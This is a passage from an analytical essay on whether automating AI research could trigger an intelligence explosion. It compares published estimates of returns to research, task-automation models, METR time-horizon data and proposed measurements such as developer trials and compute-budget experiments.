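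The choice of whom to count matters as much as the choice of how to measure progress. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector has grown by about 23% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, the first count gives an $r$ of 1.07 and the second gives 4.4. The narrow count leaves out people whose ideas the companies use. For example, residual connections, which help train very deep networks and are part of every transformer, came from computer vision.

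### The published estimates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, divides growth rates in this way for several kinds of software and puts $r$ between 1 and 4. Also in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as the research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses company staff as the input and measures progress mainly by the fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of performance.

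| Source | Field | Research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Forethought | Several | Varies | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | Researchers, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
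| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly running AI models | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For example, Erdil and colleagues base their estimate on the nine-month halving time for computer vision, Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure, and it also contributes to the 2026 estimate. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most relevant to today's AI, and its whole range is above 1. However, it uses papers to measure research effort, which may be a poor measure for companies that publish little.

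Even a correct $r$ doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages the exponents Ho and Whitfill estimated for their three fields, giving a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. With research fully automated and no other bottlenecks, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But a $\lambda$ of 1.4 means that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times faster, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. With the same $r$ and a $\lambda$ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. With Davidson and Houlden's $\lambda$ of 0.6, it takes about three years.

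Historical data can't easily show which $\lambda$ is right. When software and research input both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ but not the two exponents separately.

### Counting compute as a research input

Counts of staff and papers leave out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill corrected for this with figures from OpenAI. Since late 2022, the company's staff has grown at a rate of about 0.85 a year and its spending on compute at about 1.3. They estimate that training efficiency has grown at about 1.1, and dividing this by the growth rate of staff alone gives an $r$ of 1.3.

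They then gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Research input grew at

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85 \approx 1.15,$$

and $r$ falls to 0.96.

The return can fall much further if chips are fixed. Suppose the compute-labour elasticity is 1 and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. Then only thinking work grows during an explosion, and because its weight is one third, the return falls to 0.32. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and leaves all their other estimates below 1.

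This correction is too large if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If they multiply the number of experiments and the number of researchers by the same factor, the relevant figure is 0.96.

Davidson and Houlden make a different argument for a smaller correction. If the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, their number has not grown, so past progress came from extra thinking. In that case, the estimate of 1.3, based on staff alone, is the better guide to a future with fixed chips. The same company data can support 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32, depending on which experiments matter and how better algorithms change the compute they need.

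### More researchers or better ones

The argument for the threshold assumes that doubling the software doubles the research workforce. That assumption is reasonable if the improvement halves the compute needed to run a model, because the same chips can then run twice as many copies. But most estimates of $r$ measure training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth.

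Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends heavily on this conversion. They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce, because the models are more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other improvements after the main training run add to progress | 4 |
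| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would give a final $r$ of 1.02, and using 2.5 would give 1.5. Leaving out the allowance for improvements after the main training run would lower their final $r$ from 1.2 to 0.83.

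They also tried a version that ignores gains in capability and counts only reductions in the compute needed to run a model. Training efficiency overstates these reductions, so the starting estimate falls from 1.4 to about 1. Accounting for techniques such as training a small model to imitate a large one raises it again, to somewhere between 1 and 2. They conclude that $r$ is still fairly likely to be above 1 even without any gain in capability, but this range also rests on rough judgements, and they don't apply the table's three downward adjustments to it.

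The standard equation treats better researchers as extra researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out the strange implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If many mediocre researchers can't replace an excellent one, gains in capability are worth more than treating them as extra researchers implies, and $r$ is higher.

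To avoid the problem, the 2026 paper separates the range of research tasks that AI can do from AI's efficiency on tasks it already does. The paper's $r$ of 1.07 covers only that efficiency. An explosion requires both $r$ and the paper's measure of growing capability to be above 1.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Efficiency growth, the top half of the fraction, is the most disputed input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four measurements of it. Dividing each one by the growth of company staff (0.86 a year) gives very different returns:

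| What researchers measured | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 7 months | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 8 months | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.07 |
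| Improvements in language models that help equally at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 8 years | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute that leading companies use. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale, above all the transformer, contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else a factor of 2.6.

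If scale-dependent gains arrive only while compute keeps growing, a company with fixed chips could expect an $r$ of about 0.1, and its progress would fade almost at once. That is probably too pessimistic, because the factor of 2.6 leaves out any algorithm that works best on large training runs, and a company with today's chips could still discover more of those. But the higher figures are probably too optimistic for fixed chips, since each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements.

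Davidson and Houlden take a middle path in adjusting for fixed hardware. Instead of a nine-month doubling time for efficiency, they use OpenAI's estimate of 16 months for image classifiers. They prefer this estimate here because it holds the level of capability fixed, which limits the gains from algorithms that work only at new scales.

The other measurements are uncertain too. For language model training, the statistical range for the time efficiency takes to double is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which by itself puts $r$ anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1. The figure for running costs doesn't require converting training efficiency into numbers of workers, but it comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The raw price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the task. Those declines also reflect cheaper hardware,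 companies' pricing decisions and extra compute spent on training to make models cheaper to run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives half the weight to running costs and a sixth to each of the other three estimates, for a weighted average of 0.92 a year. Leaving out Gundlach's figure would raise the average to 1.08 and $r$ from 1.07 to 1.26. Keeping it but taking a weighted geometric mean, a reasonable choice when the estimates differ by a factor of ten, would lower the average to 0.71 and $r$ to 0.83. How one measurement with a sixth of the weight is handled can therefore determine whether the model predicts that progress speeds up or slows down.

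A small error in the denominator, staff growth, could move $r$ across 1, because the central estimate is so close to that threshold. With efficiency growing at 0.92 a year, $r$ is above 1 if staff has grown 2.4-fold a year and below 1 if it has grown 2.6-fold.

The paper also varies all its inputs at once across 200,000 simulations. The efficiency return is above 1 in 56% of them, and an explosion occurs in 49%. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The simulations ignore experiment compute, and these percentages depend on the chosen input ranges, so they shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion.

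### The economy-wide figure

Estimates for the whole economy are much lower. Bloom and colleagues' published paper implies a $\beta$ of about 3.1 if $\lambda$ is 1, which makes $r$ about 0.32. Dividing US total factor productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 (1.41% a year) by growth in research input (5.15% a year) gives a similar figure, 0.27. With returns that low, a self-improving technology would slow down quickly.

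One problem with applying the figure to AI is that it averages very different fields. The draft betas imply an $r$ of 5 for computer chips and 0.14 for corn. AI software could lie anywhere in between, though it is probably more similar to chips.

The economy-wide figure is also less reliable than its use in growth models suggests. Bloom and colleagues estimated research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to these data, they couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. They got their best estimate of $r$, 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, only by assuming that more research speeds up progress. They think readers should trust this low figure only if they accept that assumption.

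The average across fields might still matter later. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate partly because returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and software may come to resemble other fields as researchers use up the easy improvements.

Research input also grew far more slowly in the past than it would in any intelligence explosion. At 5% a year, it takes 14 years to double, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a 900-fold increase in thinking work. The idea production function doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in any period, however short. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones and chips can run only so fast, so an $r$ estimated from decades of slow growth may overstate how much a sudden, large increase in researchers could achieve.

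## How fast are tasks automated, and do any stay human?

Forecasters who agree on every elasticity and on the returns to research can still disagree about how fast AI will automate the remaining human tasks, and whether it will ever automate all of them. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 model, tasks are complements and machines do more of them over time. Growth can explode if machines end up doing every task, in research as well as production, but it may stay modest if people keep a few essential ones, however good the machines are at everything else.

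With full automation, machines build more machines without human labor. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, machines wear out at 5% a year, and each unit of machinery produces 0.4 units of output a year. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. Machines also do the research, so technology keeps improving and growth keeps rising.

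If people have to do 5% of the tasks forever and the task elasticity is 0.3, the formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives a 3.6-fold rise in output from perfect machines in the other 95%, or 72-fold if everyone moves to the human tasks. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that improves slowly takes a growing share of spending until it limits growth in the whole economy.

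People might also always do some tasks, but a shrinking share of the total. If workers can change tasks and machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling on output rises by about $x/(1-\sigma)$ a year. With a task elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.3, the ceiling rises 2.4% a year when $x$ is 1.7% and 14% a year when $x$ is 10%. A steady $x$ gives steady growth, which is how Aghion, Jones and Jones reconciled two centuries of automation with a growth rate that hardly changed. Growth accelerates this way only if $x$ rises.

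### How hard are the hardest tasks?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that tasks differ in complexity and that better technology lets machines handle more complex ones. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If it has no maximum, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever.

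Statisticians call the amount of very difficult work the tail of the distribution. To see its effect, suppose a task's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and AI can already do every task that takes up to four hours. The table shows the share of the remaining work that stays human as that limit rises.

| How the work above four hours is spread | AI can do 8 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
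|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the limit leaves 71% | 71% | 35% | 13% |
| Each doubling of the limit leaves 41% | 41% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Each extra 10 hours leaves half | 76% | 14% | almost none |
| Evenly, with no task over 100 hours | 96% | 71% | none |

When AI can do 32-hour tasks, the work with a maximum of 100 hours looks furthest from full automation, but AI can do all of it soon afterwards. So the tasks automated so far are a poor guide to whether people will keep the last ones. The shape of the tail also affects growth. If AI's limit doubles at a steady pace and each doubling leaves people the same percentage of the remaining work, $x$ is constant and growth is steady. With the thinner tails in the last two rows, $x$ rises and growth accelerates.

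### Machines that learn from the work

Machines may also be slow to take over the last tasks because they lack data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn a task from records of it being done. The more of a task the economy does, the more data it produces and the better machines get at the task, so workers help train the machines that replace them.

Suppose a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data on that task raised to the power $\eta$. If one automated task has twice as much data as another, the machine is $2^{\eta}$ times as productive at it. That makes the task cheaper, so the economy does $2^{\eta\sigma}$ times as much of it. If $\eta\sigma$ is below 1, the task with more data generates less than twice as much new data, so the other task catches up, and machines eventually do every task. If $\eta\sigma$ is above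 1, the task with more data gets further ahead, and people may keep doing some of the other tasks permanently.

If tasks are complements ($\sigma < 1$), all of them are automated unless the returns to data are strongly increasing. Weak links hold back output in Jones and Tonetti's model, but here they also cause machines to be used for the tasks that machines do worst, because the economy needs more of those tasks.

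The last tasks still take a very long time to automate. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share falls as a power of time, which is much slower in the long run than a steady percentage decline. For example, if the human share falls to half after 10 years, it would be 33% after 20 years and 9% after 100 under the simplest power law, compared with 25% and 0.1% under a steady percentage decline. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but they would do them so inefficiently that a person is cheaper.

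Data from one task can also improve machines at another. If a chain of such spillovers connects all tasks, machines eventually take over every task, whatever the task elasticity. But automation can be very uneven along the way. A core of closely related sectors may generate data that mostly improves machines in those same sectors, while the rest of the economy still relies on people.

Slow progress on the last tasks may not prevent an explosion. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, when the stock of machines can grow, output becomes infinite in finite time even if tasks are strong complements and returns to data diminish steeply. Data doesn't wear out, and it both improves machines at their existing tasks and lets them do new ones. The paper is theoretical and gives no dates. It also assumes that doing a task produces usable data, which may not hold for work that people rarely do or never record.

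### Work that people might keep anyway

Rising wages give firms more incentive to use machines, so if a machine can do a task at any cost, it probably will eventually. The exceptions are tasks that customers want a person to do. Trammell and Korinek list some that Korinek expects to survive full automation, including childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of the values that AI systems follow. They also note that Americans still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes.

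Most of these are unlikely to be weak links. A shortage of priests or footballers doesn't stop anyone making steel or designing algorithms. Oversight might be different. If people had to approve every important decision in an AI laboratory, their time could limit the speed of research. So a task can stay human without slowing growth, and a forecaster needs to know whether the rest of the work depends on it.

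### Asking a chatbot when machines took over

No official statistics measure the share of tasks that are automated. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each one, they first asked it to list at least 100 tasks, such as engine assembly, that had been essential to the industry for decades and that people could in principle do. They then asked how automated each task was at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

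The published instructions for the car industry include a line telling the chatbot to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

According to the answers, the automated share in US private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. If the true automated share in 2023 were 64%, the rate would be only half as high. It would be hard to tell 64% from 81%, because the figure depends on how finely the list divides the work. Counting factory management as ten tasks instead of one would lower the automated share even if the work stayed the same.

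The calculation magnifies any error, because Jones and Tonetti divide by 0.7 and then by the machines' cost share of 0.35. An error of 0.1 points in the automation rate moves their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people by 0.4 points. Halving the rate therefore cuts the lower bound of that estimate from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 for private business. For software, the lower bound falls from 3.8 to −1.0, so the estimate no longer rules out that machines improve more slowly than people.

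Jones and Tonetti plan to refine their instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would catch random errors, but it would miss any error the chatbot makes every time.

### Two returns instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, looks for a measure of automation in AI research itself. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. Greater efficiency acts like a larger AI workforce. In the model, the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, and AI never quite takes over every task.

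The table applies his formula at his central task elasticity of 0.61. It gives research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

| Size of the AI workforce, compared with the human one | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 999 times | 5.8 | 207 | 957 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, making the AI workforce a hundred times larger raises output only from 4.2 to 5.8, because people still limit how much of the other half gets done. When the AI workforce is nine times the human one, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't raise output, because the company has only ten units of labour in total and already uses them as well as it can.

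An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and Tadepalli calculates a return for each:

$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research input}}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\text{rate at which the human share shrinks}}{(1-\sigma)\times\text{growth of research input}}.$$

The efficiency return, $r_E$, is the returns to research applied to the cost of running AI workers. The capability return, $r_C$, is the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both have to be above 1. If $r_E$ is below 1, the AI workforce grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If $r_C$ is below 1, the human tasks eventually limit what the growing AI workforce can produce.

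At his central values, $r_E$ is 1.07 and $r_C$ is 3.45. Each doubling of research input then cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold, though a twofold rise would be enough.

### From the length of a task to a share of the work

Several estimates of efficiency have been published, but there is no public record of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers the change in the automated share from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. On METR's tests, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

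He also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. He estimates this from 96 of METR's test tasks that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight make up 37%. He fits a Pareto distribution to the tasks above four hours, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With his estimated tail index of 1.31, that fraction is 60%.

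Part of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which a company with fixed chips couldn't keep enlarging. Tadepalli therefore counts only the 46% that he attributes to better algorithms. With horizons growing at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year and research staff at 0.86, the capability return is

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.45.$$

The tail index is the weakest part of this calculation. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, the index drops from 1.31 to 0.52, and $r_C$ drops to 1.4. That is still above 1, but if the task elasticity were also zero, $r_C$ would be 0.5.

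### What decides the simulations

Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37% of the draws, only the capability return in 7%, and both in 7%. He doesn't treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, partly because the data come from a period when people did most of the research.

The median capability return in these draws is 2.0, well below 3.45, because the ranges for the task elasticity and the tail index extend much further below his central values than above them. The median of the smaller return is 0.99.

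Knowing the exact growth rate of research staff would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the growth rate of efficiency. The task elasticity and the tail index account for only 2% each, because they affect only the capability return, which is usually well above 1.

The task elasticity matters surprisingly little here, given how much economists argue about it, but this result depends on the model leaving out experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges. If research needs experiments, chips are fixed and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, a low compute-labour elasticity would cap research output whatever the two returns were, so both could be above 1 without an explosion.

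Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it might be. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient, as if one excellent choice were equivalent to some number of adequate ones. It also doesn't cover the period after AI takes over all research, which is where Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins.

### Longer tasks and faster doubling

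METR's original tests have become too easy to measure the best models precisely. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 within two and a half months, but the 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained few very long tasks, and METR, where Cotra works, had often guessed how long those would take a person.

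METR therefore added longer and harder tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Using the new doubling time in Tadepalli's formula, with his other inputs unchanged, raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1.

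That figure is rough because it combines a growth rate from the new tasks with a tail index from the old ones. The new set probably contains a larger share of long tasks, in which case each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work. For the capability return to fall to 1, the index would have to fall to about 0.32, so that each doubling automated 20% of the remaining work instead of 60%. The share of progress due to algorithms may have changed too. But none of this affects Tadepalli's main conclusion much, because the smaller of the two returns decides the outcome, and the efficiency return is still 1.07.

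The same method gives an implausible estimate of the automated share itself. With an index of 1.31, a horizon of 27 hours implies that AI can do about 94% of the work. If people concentrated on the other 6% and the company had enough chips to run the AI workers, research output would be about 16 times higher, even at a task elasticity of zero. With Davidson and Houlden's $\lambda$ of 0.6, progress would be about five times faster, but Lifland and colleagues estimate AI's actual effect at a factor of 1.7.

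A shortage of chips may explain some of the gap, but METR's test tasks are also much tidier than real research. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, and the average task on the older tests has 3.2 of them. The tasks have a clear scope, are scored automatically, and need little outside context. Tadepalli uses only the growth of the horizon, so a constant gap between tests and real work wouldn't affect his result. But if AI is improving faster on tests than on real research, his capability return is too high.

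There are signs that this is happening. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as it does for a new research direction.

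These results undermine the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. An AI might solve a 27-hour optimisation problem but fail at a two-hour decision about what to study next.

Suppose that 5% of research hours need this kind of judgement and AI never acquires it. An explosion couldn't continue forever, for the reason Aghion, Jones and Jones gave. But if researchers spent all their time on that 5%, it would get 20 times as many hours. Research effort could therefore grow 20-fold even at a task elasticity of zero, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.6, progress would be about six times faster. This assumes that good judgement scales with the hours people spend on it, which is doubtful. Still, a small share of tasks that only humans can do is a much better argument against endless acceleration than against a few years of very fast progress.

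Tom Davidson similarly distinguishes how soon AI takes over research from what happens afterwards. After METR published its investigation of faster AI progress at Anthropic in November 2026, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that full automation was much closer than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, as AI does more of the thinking.

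### Anthropic's list of research tasks

A more direct way to measure the automated share is to list the work and check how much of it AI does. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright did this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Tadepalli, they divided the company's research and development on AI models into 378 categories of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only aggregate shares, not the list or the individual ratings, so he could not use the data to estimate his tail.

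The choice of weights could also distort such a measure. Suppose coding takes 50 of a team's 100 weekly hours, and AI then does 90% of it, leaving people 5 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. Weighted by the original hours, AI has automated 45% of the work. Weighted by current staff time, coding is only 9% of the work, and the automated share is about 8%. The first figure is the right one for the ceiling formulas, which use cost shares from before automation. Weighting by current staff time would make the automated share look low where AI had saved the most time.

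Even when the share of automated tasks is weighted correctly, speed doesn't rise smoothly with it, because automating the last few of a group of related tasks can add more speed than automating the first few, as in *Workflows and Automation*. Two laboratories could therefore both report that AI does 60% of their research tasks and have very different speed-ups, depending on whether those tasks make up complete workflows or scattered parts of them.

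## Measurements that could tell the models apart

The models predict similar effects from small changes but different effects from large ones, so even an accurate measurement of a small change may not favour any of them. A good test has to move one input far from its usual level, or measure something the models predict differently even when they predict the same total output.

### Faster tasks and faster projects

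The most direct test is to compare how much AI speeds up individual tasks with how much sooner the whole project finishes. METR ran the best-known trial of individual tasks in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

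METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these results are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all tasks and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25% of the time overall. But if developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial shows a saving of only 17%. Other developers refused to take part at all, and some ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials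 that randomise whole developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would make it harder to hold back tasks, but would give people who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

Even a perfect trial would measure only the gain on tasks. Suppose it showed that AI makes coding ten times faster, and a research team spends half its time coding and can move freely between tasks. The formulas then give:

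| Model | Total output | Code written | Share of time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law (task elasticity 0) | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 9% |
| CES, task elasticity 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4.8 times | 24% |
| Cobb-Douglas (task elasticity 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 50% |
| CES, task elasticity 2 | 5.5 times | 18 times | 91% |
| Perfect substitutes | 10 times | 20 times | 100% |

Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas predict total outputs that differ by less than a factor of two, and hardly anyone can measure research output that precisely. Their predictions for the share of time spent coding differ by more than a factor of five, and a team can measure that share with a time diary. If coding used to take half of everyone's time and now takes a tenth, coding and the other research tasks are strong complements. This assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done, not according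 to how much they enjoy working with AI.

The O-ring model with a time-limited worker gives a much larger gain. Suppose AI does five of a job's ten tasks ten times faster at the same quality. The worker then has 1.9 times as much time for each of the other five, and output rises 25-fold. No AI company has reported an overall gain close to that, which suggests that quality doesn't keep rising in proportion to time.

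### What eight times as much code implies

AI companies have published some figures on their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median reported gain was fourfold.

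Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

| Task elasticity | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
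| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If researchers write eight times as much code, the implied gain in total output barely depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks are strong complements, researchers want little extra code, so they would write that much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If tasks are substitutes, a smaller speed-up is enough because people spend more time coding. The amount of code is therefore a useful measure of how much more researchers get done, but it is weak evidence about which model is right.

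The other columns are more informative. An elasticity of zero is impossible, because code would then grow only in proportion to other work, which even instant coding could at most double. Kwa thinks that researchers at Anthropic probably spend more than 17% of their time coding and that their coding has sped up by a factor of less than 23, which would put the elasticity above 0.5.

That limit depends on the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for each task, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has increased only 4.4-fold. A 17% share of research time spent on coding would then imply an elasticity of about 0.4, making stronger bottlenecks plausible again. Researchers may also write code for Cadillac tasks, which adds little value. Kwa considers these problems and still estimates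 that AI coding agents have raised a researcher's output about 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

A whole company's research speed depends on compute as well as researchers' output. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output then speeds up research 1.77-fold. With the same weights but an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 0.5, the speed-up is 1.55-fold. Both results are close to Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 for AI's actual effect, and the uncertainty about the 2.8 is larger than the gap between the two results. So the present speed-up at leading companies doesn't show how severe the compute bottleneck will be.

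OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures with similar problems. By mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that research staff worked. If an agent got as much done in a day as a person, this would be like having 4.1 times as many researchers, and with Davidson and Houlden's $\lambda$ of 0.6, research would go 2.3 times faster. But running time doesn't measure output, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more compute by then, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

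Some signs of weak links are already visible. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. These backlogs are evidence that tasks are complements, but they don't show how strong the complementarity is, because any elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 would produce them.

### Giving teams different amounts of compute

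Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data on software progress, and that experiments would now be more informative. One of their proposals is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. This would test the compute-labour elasticity directly, without the price data from which Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers.

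The size of the cut in compute matters a lot. The table shows how much research output remains when a team loses compute but keeps its staff, assuming thinking and compute start with equal weight.

| Compute-labour elasticity | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 30% |

Halving the budget would be nearly useless as a test, because luck alone makes research teams differ by much more than six percentage points. Cutting it to a hundredth would separate the models clearly, but few companies would do that to a good team for long enough to see results.

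Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives to an experiment that varies human labour. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling the researchers should raise research input by 33% if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, and by 41% if it is 1. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

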